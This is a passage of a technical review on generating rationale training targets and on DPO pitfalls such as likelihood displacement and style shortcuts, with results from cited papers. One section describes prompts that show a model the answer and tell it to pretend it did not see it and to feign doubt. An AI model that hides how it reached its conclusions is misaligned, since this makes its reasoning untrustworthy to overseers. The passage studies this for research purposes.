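Suppose a model answering the grapes question writes the rationale about paying at the till 60% of the time, the false one about refrigerated carts 10% of the time, and the one for "super market" 30% of the time. Discarding the "super market" rationale leaves the other two with shares of 86% and 14%, the same six-to-one ratio as before. So sampling rationales without showing the model the answer, then keeping those that reach the correct answer, draws from the right distribution, which still includes the false claim about refrigerated carts.

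A model that has read "Assigned option: grocery cart" draws its rationales from a different distribution. It might begin "A grocery cart is clearly the best choice", which it would rarely write before working out the answer. Peng and colleagues write P(R | Q, A) for the rationales a model produces with the answer in its prompt, so the same notation can refer to either distribution. In principle, a developer could correct for the difference by giving more weight to rationales that the model would also have written without the answer, but STaR doesn't weight its rationales.

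The model is shown the gold answer because sampling without it can take many attempts. If a model reaches the gold answer once in 100 attempts on its own, it needs 100 attempts on average to produce one usable rationale, and that one may be a lucky guess.

### What the mismatch costs in mathematics

Lee and colleagues compared answer-blind and answer-conditioned solutions, varying only the prompt. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, wrote two solutions to each maths problem under each prompt. The answer-conditioned prompt included the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept the first correct solution under each prompt and used only the 935 problems that Qwen solved under both. They fine-tuned Qwen on each set of solutions with identical settings and no answers in the training prompts.

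The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. The differences come from unrounded scores.

| Test | Answer-blind (%) | Answer-conditioned (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, competition maths | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva, university science | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025, olympiad maths | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training. Training on the answer-blind solutions left that score unchanged, while training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered it. The drop took only about 20 updates, since training made one pass through 935 solutions in batches of 48. Scores did not fall on the easiest level of MATH-500 but fell about 20 points on the two hardest. The AIME test has only 60 problems, but the score on it fell at least 26 points in all three runs.

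Answer-conditioned solutions were usually shorter, which might have explained the result. The researchers cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, and a model trained on the shortened solutions still scored 95.0%.

#### Stating the answer early

The answer-conditioned solutions more often stated the answer early than the answer-blind ones did. Lee and colleagues call a solution answer-first if the gold answer appears in the first 20% of the reasoning. By this definition, 47.4% of the answer-conditioned solutions were answer-first, compared with 26.6% of the answer-blind ones.

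On MATH-500, where neither model could see the answer, the model trained on answer-conditioned solutions also stated its final answer early more often than the other (48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5%). It gave no answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%, and its solutions were on average 29% longer, even though it had trained on shorter ones. The researchers' explanation is that it had learned to write towards a known answer and had not practised finding an unknown one.

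To test whether early answers cause the harm, they split the 935 answer-conditioned solutions into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it late or not at all. They trained a model on each group and two more on the answer-blind solutions to the same problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run.

| Problems | Answer-blind (%) | Answer-conditioned (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
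| Those with an early answer when the model saw it | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| The rest | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The early group lowered accuracy about three and a half times as much as the other group, and the difference between the two losses averaged 16.9 points over three runs. The researchers then deleted the line in each early solution that first gave the answer, usually about 1.4% of the text, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, so that line accounted for most of the loss.

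Stating the answer early did no harm when the model had found the answer itself. For the first group of problems, nearly half of the solutions written without access to the answer also stated it early, and the model trained on them scored 94.0%. A developer should therefore filter out texts that state the answer early only if they were written with the answer provided.

#### The wording of the instruction

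In another test, the researchers kept the answer in the prompt and changed what they asked the model to do with it.

| Prompt for writing the solutions | MATH-500 after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer not shown | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, neutral "out-of-band" instruction | 94.3 |
| Answer shown, neutral "final-check" instruction | 93.7 |
| Answer shown, instruction to derive it first and reveal it at the end | 90.7 |
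| Answer shown, instruction to reach it | 78.9 |

Just showing the model the answer lowered the score by about one point, and asking it to reason towards that answer lowered it by about another 15. This is a concern for assignment prompts, because "Make the most convincing case you can" also asks the model to reason towards a given answer.

#### Other models and rescued problems

The accuracy loss varied widely across eight models, each trained on its own solutions. It was 29.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.2 points for a version of Llama 8B trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The more a model's answer-first rate rose when it was given the answer, the more accuracy it lost (correlation 0.96). Eight models is a small sample, but the rate is easy to measure before training. Accuracy also fell when Qwen3-8B was trained on solutions from other model families (by 10.2 and 14.8 points) and when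 the task was writing code (by about 9 points).

The main experiment used only problems that Qwen could solve unaided, whereas STaR shows the model the answer only for problems it fails to solve. Lee and colleagues also tested STaR's arrangement, by adding solutions to those harder problems, written with the answer shown, to a set written without it. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 without the added solutions and 91.2% with them, when they made up 45.8% of the data. A second model scored 1.5 points lower with them. Leaving out the hard problems therefore worked better in these maths experiments.

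### Does the same loss occur on multiple-choice questions?

Performance on multiple-choice tests did not drop, which matters at least as much here as the maths results. Lee and colleagues tested this with 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 2,000 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

| Test | Untrained (%) | Answer-blind (%) | Answer-conditioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
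| GPQA-Diamond | 41.9 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU subset | 54.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The answer-conditioned model scored 2.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 0.8 points lower on MMLU, and both differences could be due to chance. The researchers argue that a damaged ability to derive answers doesn't matter much here because the model answers these questions by selecting an option.

But these were the same models that had trained on the 935 maths problems, and none had trained on rationales for multiple-choice questions. The test therefore shows that answer-conditioned maths training did no visible extra harm to multiple-choice performance, but not that an answer-conditioned rationale about grapes is as good a fine-tuning target as an answer-blind one.

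The GPQA-Diamond test could also have missed a moderate loss, because a single score on its 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The standard error on MMLU's 2,000 questions is about 1.1 points, so the MMLU result is more reassuring. The GPQA-Diamond scores are also surprisingly low. Peng and colleagues measured 58.1% for an untrained Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.9% here. The test settings differed, and if Qwen used its reasoning less in the lower-scoring test, damage to that reasoning would be harder to detect.

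In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond scores fell after training on answer-conditioned rationales, from 58.1% to 49.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 64.1% to 60.6% for Qwen3-32B. The training data came from general chat, so the difference in subject between training and test may have caused much of the fall, and they trained no answer-blind model for comparison on this test. The way the rationales were written evidently mattered too, because a different method of writing them with the answer visible recovered most of the loss for the smaller model and all of it for the larger one.

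The most direct evidence for everyday multiple-choice questions is still STaR, where rescued rationales came with a gain of 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA. Together, these results suggest that the risk depends on how much derivation a question needs. The grapes question takes two facts about shops and one short inference, so there is little derivation to damage. An LSAT passage or a GPQA physics question is closer to a maths problem, despite being multiple-choice, so answer-conditioned targets may not be safe there.

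### Measuring dependence on the answer

An answer-first rate detects only one sign that a rationale depends on an answer its writer could see. Peng and colleagues propose three measures of this dependence. They designed the measures for open-ended chat, where the "answer" is a whole reply, so not all of them apply to multiple-choice questions.

**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that reappear in the rationale, with rarer words counting for more. Words that appear in the question don't count. A multiple-choice question includes every option, so an answer such as "grocery cart" has no words left to count and its score is zero by definition.

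**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much the answer helps to predict the rationale as the model writes it:

average over tokens of [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the model gives two possible next words a probability of one half each, the entropy is one bit. If seeing the answer makes the next word certain, the entropy falls to zero. A high average drop means the answer influenced the text throughout, even if the text never mentions it. To save computation, the researchers measured the drop at five points in each rationale.

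**Probabilistic anchoring** works in the other direction and measures how much the rationale helps to predict the answer:

[log P(A | Q, R) − log P(A | Q)] ÷ [−log P(A | Q)]

The logarithms are averaged per token, and the researchers limit the result to between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 for a one-token answer whose probability rises from 25% to 50%. COALITION selects rationales for almost the same property, a rise in the probability of the gold answer. A good rationale should make its conclusion more likely, so a high score is suspicious only when the rationale reveals the answer without giving reasons for it. Trajectory anchoring is the most useful of the three for multiple-choice targets.

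#### Telling the model to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to show the model the answer and tell it not to reveal that it saw it. *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this for maths and science questions that were too hard for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt gives the answer as a hint and adds "Pretend you did not see this and instead reason to this answer." It also warns of a penalty for mentioning the hint and suggests acting out a moment of doubt. The researchers then discarded every response that contained the word "hint", which removes responses that admit to using the hint but not those that use it without saying so. They mixed the remaining responses with ones generated without the answer and later applied reinforcement learning, so their results don't show the effect of the instruction alone.

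Peng and colleagues found that such instructions can backfire. They compared three prompts: a neutral request for reasoning connecting the question to the answer, one with an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end, and one with stronger warnings. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-4B on a common scale, where lower means less dependence. The last row is their own method.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
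|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

When the model was told to hide the answer, the answer appeared slightly less in the text but influenced the writing more. The researchers compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of one. They argue that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away.

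The evidence for this effect is weaker than the explanation suggests. On Qwen3-8B, hiding the answer raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier measure seemed to show the effect, but the researchers dropped it, partly because it no longer did so in a more careful rerun. Results after training were also mixed. For Qwen3-8B, the stronger warning raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of single replies, from 50.8 to 52.8, but lowered it on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, from 38.2 to 33.0.

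The instruction to hide the answer is almost the same as the "derive first" instruction that recovered about three quarters of the loss for Lee and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. Lee and colleagues' baseline prompt included an instruction to reach the answer, and almost any other wording improved on it. Peng and colleagues' baseline was already neutral, and hiding the answer added little or made things worse. In the maths experiment, the two neutral instructions also beat "derive first". Neutral wording therefore seems to be the main goal, with a ban on early mentions of the answer as a weaker substitute.

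#### Writing a skeleton first

The method that Peng and colleagues recommend has two stages. The model first sees the question and answer and writes a skeleton, a list of steps with labels such as "retrieval", "inference" and "evaluation". Each step describes what to do without giving its result. The model then writes the full rationale by following the skeleton, with the answer still visible. A skeleton for the grapes question might be:

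```
[Retrieval] Recall what "checking out" means in a shop.
[Inference] Work out where unpaid goods are at that moment.
[Evaluation] Compare each option with that place.
```

Models sometimes left out the labels or put the answer in the skeleton, so the researchers also fine-tuned a large model to write skeletons and rationales properly and used its output as training data. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B after training on each kind of rationale. GPQA-Diamond and AIME scores are percentages.

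| Training rationales | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeletons from a fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeletons helped on every test, but the model still scored lower on GPQA-Diamond and AIME than before training. No method of writing rationales fully prevented the decline at this size when the dataset had little connection to science or maths.

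A smaller experiment with 16,000 questions included answer-blind rationales. On ArenaHard, a model trained on the best of three answer-blind attempts scored 46.7, compared with 44.0 for the neutral answer-visible prompt, 48.2 for the skeleton prompt and 55.1 for the fine-tuned skeleton writer. The order was the same with a different teacher model. So an answer-visible method can beat answer-blind sampling when the supplied answers are good and the prompt keeps the model from simply justifying them. There is less to gain from showing an answer key, which supplies only the name of an option, than from showing a chat answer, which is a detailed reply with a lot to learn from.

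### Choosing how to write the targets

The safest way to start is to sample rationales without showing the model the correct answer, then check the answer and reasoning as usual. PODA also started this way and revealed the answer only after the model made a mistake.

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to collect lucky guesses this way. With five options, a model guessing at random has an 89% chance of reaching the gold answer at least once in ten attempts, and a 59% chance in four. One safeguard is to use a question's rationales only if at least half of the attempts reach the gold answer. This discards some hard questions, but the few correct attempts on those questions are the ones most likely to rest on bad reasoning.

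For the questions that remain, the developer can leave them out or show the model the answer. The maths results favour leaving them out and STaR's CommonsenseQA result favours including them, so it is worth training a small model each way. If the prompt does show the answer, it should ask for a derivation and not for a defence. The wording below is new and needs a trial run:

```
Question: Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?
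Options: mouth; grocery cart; super market; fruit basket; fruit market
Answer key: grocery cart

Solve the question from the facts it gives and what you know.
Compare the options before you choose one, and end with "The
answer is", followed by your choice. Use the answer key only to
check your conclusion. If your reasoning leads to a different
option, give that option.
```

The last sentence lets the model disagree with the answer key. A rationale that concludes another option is correct can't be used as a fine-tuning target, but it may indicate that the key is wrong.

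The last resort is to drop answer-conditioned rationales that state the answer near the start. The 20% threshold comes from reasoning that runs to thousands of words, and it makes little sense for a 50-word rationale, where it covers only the first ten words. A short rationale may also have to name several options to compare them. A better criterion is whether the rationale commits to an answer before giving any reason, with a sentence such as "The answer is grocery cart" or "A grocery cart is clearly best". Deleting that sentence may be enough, as it largely was in the maths experiment.

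Using the same assignment prompt for all five options keeps the two sides of a DPO pair similar in style, but it produces the kind of rationale that hurt maths performance most when used for SFT. For each gold answer, a developer can use a rationale generated without seeing the answer as the SFT target, and pair a second one, generated with the assignment prompt, with the distractor rationales for DPO.

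## Using wrong-option rationales as rejected examples in DPO

The DPO loss falls whenever a correct-option rationale gains probability relative to a wrong-option one. This can happen even when the correct-option rationale becomes less probable, if the wrong-option one falls further. It can also happen because the model has learned an irrelevant difference between the two texts, such as a strained tone in one of them. The loss curve doesn't reveal either problem, so a developer has to track other metrics too.

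### The loss and its gradient

DPO gives every text a score, its implicit reward, that measures how much training has changed the text's probability:

reward(y) = β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the text, π is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen reference model. The logarithms are natural, and β is a positive constant, often 0.1. As in SFT, the prompt contains the question and its options but no assignment line. The loss for one pair is:

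loss = −log σ(reward(c) − reward(d))

The chosen rationale is c, the rejected one is d, and σ is the logistic function. The margin is the reward for c minus the reward for d. A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss approaches zero as the margin grows. With a larger β, a smaller change in probability produces the same margin, so the model stays closer to the reference model.

Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues write as:

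gradient = −β × σ(reward(d) − reward(c)) × [∇log π(c | x) − ∇log π(d | x)]

∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, with the same multiplier on both. The σ term weights the pair and is largest when the rewards rank the rejected text above the chosen one. The weight is 0.77 at a margin of −1.2 and 0.23 at a margin of 1.2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

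Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the model already strongly prefers the correct rationale, because the model and the reference are identical at first and all rewards are zero. Later, the weight shifts to the pairs that the model is slowest to learn. Some are useful hard cases, but others may have a wrong answer key, which conflicts with what the model learns from other questions.

The chosen and rejected texts can affect training unequally even though DPO gives their log-probabilities equal multipliers. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss becomes more sensitive to a text's probability as that probability shrinks, so the rejected text can come to dominate training. In theory, the model can reduce the loss to zero just by driving the rejected text's probability to zero, as long as the chosen text keeps some probability.

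### Why SFT comes first

When the reference model didn't generate the preference pairs, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen texts to bring the reference closer to the source of the data. The reference here is therefore the model after SFT on the correct-option rationales.

SFT on correct rationales alone also tends to make wrong ones more probable. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on correct maths solutions raised the log-probabilities of incorrect ones almost as much. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) found the same "pull-up" effect. The cart and super market rationales share a subject, a layout and much of their vocabulary, so training on one probably makes the other more likely too. DPO can then make the wrong rationale less likely relative to the correct one.

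But doing SFT first also makes the chosen texts more likely to lose probability during DPO. *From r to Q* (2024) explains that the average reward of texts the reference model would write starts at zero and falls as the trained model diverges from the reference model. After SFT on the chosen texts, those texts are typical of what the reference model writes, so their rewards tend to fall with the average. In the paper's experiment, the rewards of the chosen texts stayed above zero without an SFT stage.

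### Two outcomes with the same loss

A rationale of 60 tokens, each with a probability of about 50%, has a log-probability of about −42. Suppose the reference model gives the cart rationale −42 and the super market rationale −45, and β is 0.1. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Log-probability of chosen text | Log-probability of rejected text | Reward of chosen text | Reward of rejected text | Margin | Loss |
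|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Case A | −40 | −55 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| Case B | −47 | −62 | −0.5 | −1.7 | 1.2 | 0.263 |

The cart rationale becomes about seven times more likely in case A and about 148 times less likely in case B (e⁵ ≈ 148). The loss is the same because the gap between the two log-probabilities widens by 12 in both cases, from 3 to 15.

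Real training runs can look like case B. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, over many passes through 100 preference pairs.

| Pass through the data | Chosen text | Rejected text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

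A thousand passes is far more than anyone would normally use, but the chosen texts had already lost 33 points by the hundredth.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues described the problem in *Smaug* (2024) and suspected that pairs with nearly identical wording caused it. Later that year, Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the chosen texts falls even as the loss improves. They call this benign if the lost probability goes to equally good texts and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In case B, the displacement would be harmless if the probability went to other sound arguments for the grocery cart, but not if it went to arguments for the fruit market.

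They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both texts in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

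Their analysis blames similarity inside the model. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Let C be the sum of the embeddings across the chosen text and D the sum across the rejected text. Their similarity score, CHES, is:

CHES = C · D − C · C

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two lists point the same way. In tests on general chat data, pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the chosen texts' log-probability. Edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the falls. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected text longer than the chosen one, which is a reason to limit the length of wrong-option rationales.

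Displacement remains unsolved. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and its variants, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for loss functions that resist it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the fall in the chosen response's probability to a few outlier tokens. A chosen rationale can therefore become much less likely even if most of its wording is about as likely as before.

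### What goes wrong with rationales written to order

#### The answer line

Every chosen rationale ends by naming the gold answer, and every rejected one ends by naming a distractor. The model can therefore lower the loss by changing only the probabilities of the last few words. Suppose it has a 95% chance of writing "mouth" after the rationale for "mouth" and the words "The answer is". Cutting that chance to about 0.0006% gives a margin of 1.2, even if nothing else changes. The model is then just as likely to write the bad argument as before, but has learned to follow it with a different answer.

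Option letters add another shortcut if the answer key is unbalanced. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single feature predicts which text is the chosen one:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p − q|

Here p is the share of chosen texts with the feature and q is the share of rejected texts with it. If A is the correct answer to 40% of five-option questions (p = 0.40), only 15% of the wrong options are labeled A (q = 0.15). Preferring the text that ends in A then identifies the chosen text 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the options removes this advantage.

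#### A strained tone

The same formula applies to style. If "arguably" appears in half of the wrong-option rationales and a tenth of the correct-option ones, a model can identify the chosen text 70% of the time from that word alone. Using one prompt for all five options reduces such differences, but the model that writes the rationales may still write differently when defending a wrong answer.

Curci and colleagues studied this problem in general instruction data, where the larger of two models always wrote the chosen text. For two pairs of models, they trained a classifier on formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, in answers to maths problems. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen text above a random rejected one, was 83% for the first pair and 100% for the second. The first pair's answers barely differed in length, so matching lengths would not have solved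 the problem.

DPO on data from a single pair of models gave higher reward accuracy (the share of training pairs with a positive margin) but worse benchmark results than DPO on data from many models. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the original multi-model dataset raised the average score by 4.8 points, whereas the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. Generator style explains only part of this gap, because the original dataset also used a model to judge which text was better. Using nine generators without a judge improved the average for three of four trained models, which supports the researchers' explanation, but the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

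#### Rejected texts that the model would never write

Suppose the reference model gives the mouth rationale a log-probability of −110. Lowering it to −122 produces a margin of 1.2 and reduces the pair's weight to 0.23, less than half its initial influence on training. But the model's answers may not have changed at all, because it was already extremely unlikely to generate that rationale.

Lowering the probability of text that is already improbable can also do harm. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. When an update lowers an improbable token's score, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable token gains the most, and nearly all the others lose probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and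 links it to models that get stuck repeating common phrases. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise describes probability concentrating on a few outputs while the chosen and rejected texts both become less probable.

This could help explain the endless repetition after DPO in the EDIT experiments. GPT-3.5 wrote the rejected texts, so some of them may have been very improbable under Llama 2 7B. No one has directly tested whether this or overlap between the paired texts contributed to the repetition.

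#### True statements in a rejected text

DPO also lowers the probability of true sentences in a rejected text, such as the opening of the super market rationale. But if both rationales open with exactly the same sentence, its terms in the gradient cancel out. Lin and Han use this property to focus training on the point where two solutions diverge. If a shared sentence follows different openings, its terms cancel only partially, because the model predicts it from different contexts.

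*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. In one example, two responses were almost the same, but one ended with the correct answer, "North Queensland Cowboys", and the other with "North Queensland". Penalizing the wrong response also penalized tokens that the model represented almost identically to those in the correct one.

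#### One chosen text in several pairs

If the cart rationale appears in four pairs, training initially pushes its probability up four times as strongly as it pushes each rejected rationale's probability down. The model may then memorise the cart rationale's wording instead of learning to reason about shops.

A joint loss can treat the four distractors as one example. *TrueBrief* (2026) uses this approach for summaries, with several inaccurate summaries as rejected texts and no ranking among them. The underlying formula is:

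loss = −log [exp(reward(c)) ÷ (exp(reward(c)) + Σ exp(reward(dᵢ)))]

The sum covers all the rejected texts. With four of them, the initial push on the chosen text is 0.8β, compared with 2β for four separate pairs. The ratio between the upward and downward pushes is unchanged, so the sum limits each question's influence but does not add variety. To add variety, the developer needs a different sound rationale for the gold answer in each pair, which requires more generation and checking.

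### Changing the loss

#### A likelihood term on the chosen text

The simplest remedy for displacement is to keep training on the chosen text with the SFT loss while DPO runs. Pang and colleagues did this in Iterative RPO:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(c | x) ÷ (number of tokens in c)

The experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.1. Llama 2 70B Chat first answered each training question 30 times (20 for MATH), without seeing the answer. Responses with the correct answer became chosen texts, and those with a wrong answer became rejected texts. The trained model then generated the pairs for the next round and served as its reference model. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The final row gives results after four rounds for GSM8K and three for the other tests.

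| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen texts | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen texts, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term, final round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised the GSM8K score by 11.3 points in a single round. Running SFT before DPO did not produce the same gain, and Iterative RPO scored 73.1% whether or not it started from an SFT model. The log-probabilities of the chosen texts fell under ordinary DPO but rose with the likelihood term.

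ARC-Challenge is the closest of these tests to CommonsenseQA, and the term mattered much less there. One round scored 84.8%, compared with 83.5% for SFT followed by DPO. With 1,172 test questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the difference could be due to chance. Under ordinary DPO, the chosen texts' log-probabilities barely rose on this test but did not collapse, so the term had less to correct.

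These pairs also came from the model's own attempts. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary for texts from other sources, such as other models, and assigned rationales are texts of this kind.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that the term lowered accuracy, as the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected texts rose. The paper suggests that the term helps mainly when the SFT model has not yet learned its targets well. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) got better results on general chat data by using difficult pairs for SFT than by adding the term to DPO.

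α is also hard to set. Cho and colleagues warn that with α at 1 and β at 0.1, the likelihood term pushes the chosen text at least ten times as hard as DPO does, which could pull the model away from the reference and cause overfitting. But their formula, unlike Pang and colleagues', does not divide the likelihood term by the number of tokens. With that division, the likelihood term for a 60-token rationale has a multiplier of about 0.017, while DPO's starts at 0.05. The likelihood term becomes stronger than DPO only when the margin passes about 1.6.

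*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the DPO and SFT losses in TRL, a common training library, by setting `loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"]` and `loss_weights=[1.0, 1.0]`. Before copying a value of α from a paper, developers should check whether the library averages the SFT loss over tokens.

#### DPO-Positive and related losses

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the chosen text becomes less likely than it is under the reference model:

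loss = −log σ(reward(c) − reward(d) − λ × max(0, −reward(c)))

In case A, the chosen text's reward is positive, so the penalty is zero. In case B, the reward is −0.5, so with λ = 5 the penalty is 2.5. This lowers the margin from 1.2 to −1.3 and raises the loss from 0.26 to 1.54. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) notes that Pal and colleagues used values of λ from 5 to 500.

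The penalty discourages a fall in the chosen text's probability but does nothing extra to raise it above where it started. Cho and colleagues show that a model can still minimise this loss by driving the rejected text's probability to zero. Their alternative, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected text's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained model's probability and the reference model's. Once the trained model gives the rejected text a low probability, lowering it further barely changes the loss, so further improvement has to come from raising the chosen text's probability.

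Lin and Han's alternative scores the two texts separately:

loss = −log σ(reward(c)) − log σ(−reward(d))

The experiment used 4,000 pairs of maths solutions. Qwen3-8B wrote the wrong solutions itself, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected them with as few edits as possible. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 46.8% before training, 46.9% after DPO and 51.5% after training with the separate terms. A version with a moving threshold reached 52.1%. SFT on the corrected solutions alone reached 50.5%, so most of the gain was possible without the rejected solutions.

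The table applies these losses to the two cases, assuming 60 tokens in the chosen text. The Bounded DPO figures use an equal mixture of the two models.

| Loss | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| Bounded DPO | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Separate terms | 0.91 | 1.14 |

Every alternative gives case A the lower loss, but the sizes are not comparable between rows. Under all of them, a model can still use tone or the answer line to tell the texts apart, and preventing this requires better pairs.

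### Changing the pairs

#### Matching style and length

Besides keeping the two rationales similar in format and length, a developer can divide each rationale's reward by its number of tokens to reduce the remaining effect of length. But Curci and colleagues used this length-normalized DPO throughout and still saw the harm from single-pair data.

Before DPO training, developers can test for leftover differences by fitting a simple classifier on features that shouldn't matter, such as word count, punctuation and hedging words, and checking how often it identifies the chosen text for unseen questions. If accuracy is well above 50%, they can use the most predictive features to identify what to fix in the prompt.

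Making the chosen and rejected rationales similar can increase displacement. The evidence on near-copies is mixed. DPO collapsed in the EDIT experiments, but not with Lin and Han's minimally edited pairs, where it raised accuracy from 10.9% to 31.8% on Connect4, a board game absent from the training data. Their rejected texts came from the model being trained, which may be why the overlap didn't cause a collapse. For assigned rationales, it seems safest to match tone, layout and length but have the model write each argument independently.

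#### Leaving out the answer line

The developer can exclude "The answer is mouth." and the matching line in the rejected rationale from the DPO loss, so that the margin comes only from the reasoning. EDIT's second stage goes further and trains only on the words that differ between the two rationales. Masking the answer line is better than deleting it, because if the text ends after the reasoning and the end-of-text marker stays in the loss, the model may learn to stop without answering.

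DPO may lose little useful information when the end of a text is left out. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut the texts in a general chat dataset to 40% or 50% of their length, and DPO worked about as well as with the full texts. But an early cut could be worse for rationales, because it can remove the error. The "super market" argument, for example, starts with a true statement and goes wrong only at the end. Masking only the answer line avoids this problem, but DPO then no longer trains the final choice directly, so the model must learn from SFT to state an answer that follows from its reasoning.

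#### Sampling wrong answers

Instead of requesting an argument for each distractor, the developer can have the SFT model answer the question many times and use its wrong attempts as rejected examples. These are texts the model can produce itself, and they come from the same prompt as the correct ones, so the model has less chance of learning to tell them apart by tone. *3D-Properties* (2024) simulated DPO by giving texts from the model itself a high starting probability and texts from elsewhere a low one. Displacement was relatively mild when both the chosen and rejected texts started high. This was a toy model, but the result fits the squeezing effect.

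The drawback of sampling is that a good model makes few mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, all 30 attempts at a question will be correct in about 21% of cases. Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 ARC pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though they raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last round. Sampling also covers only the distractors the model chooses, so "mouth" might never appear.

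Another option is to make the assigned rationales more probable before DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes training on both the chosen and rejected texts during SFT, and finds that other responses then lose probability more slowly during DPO. Here, that would mean first training the model to argue for wrong answers. If DPO failed to undo this, the model would be worse than before, so sampled mistakes are a safer first choice.

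### What to log during training

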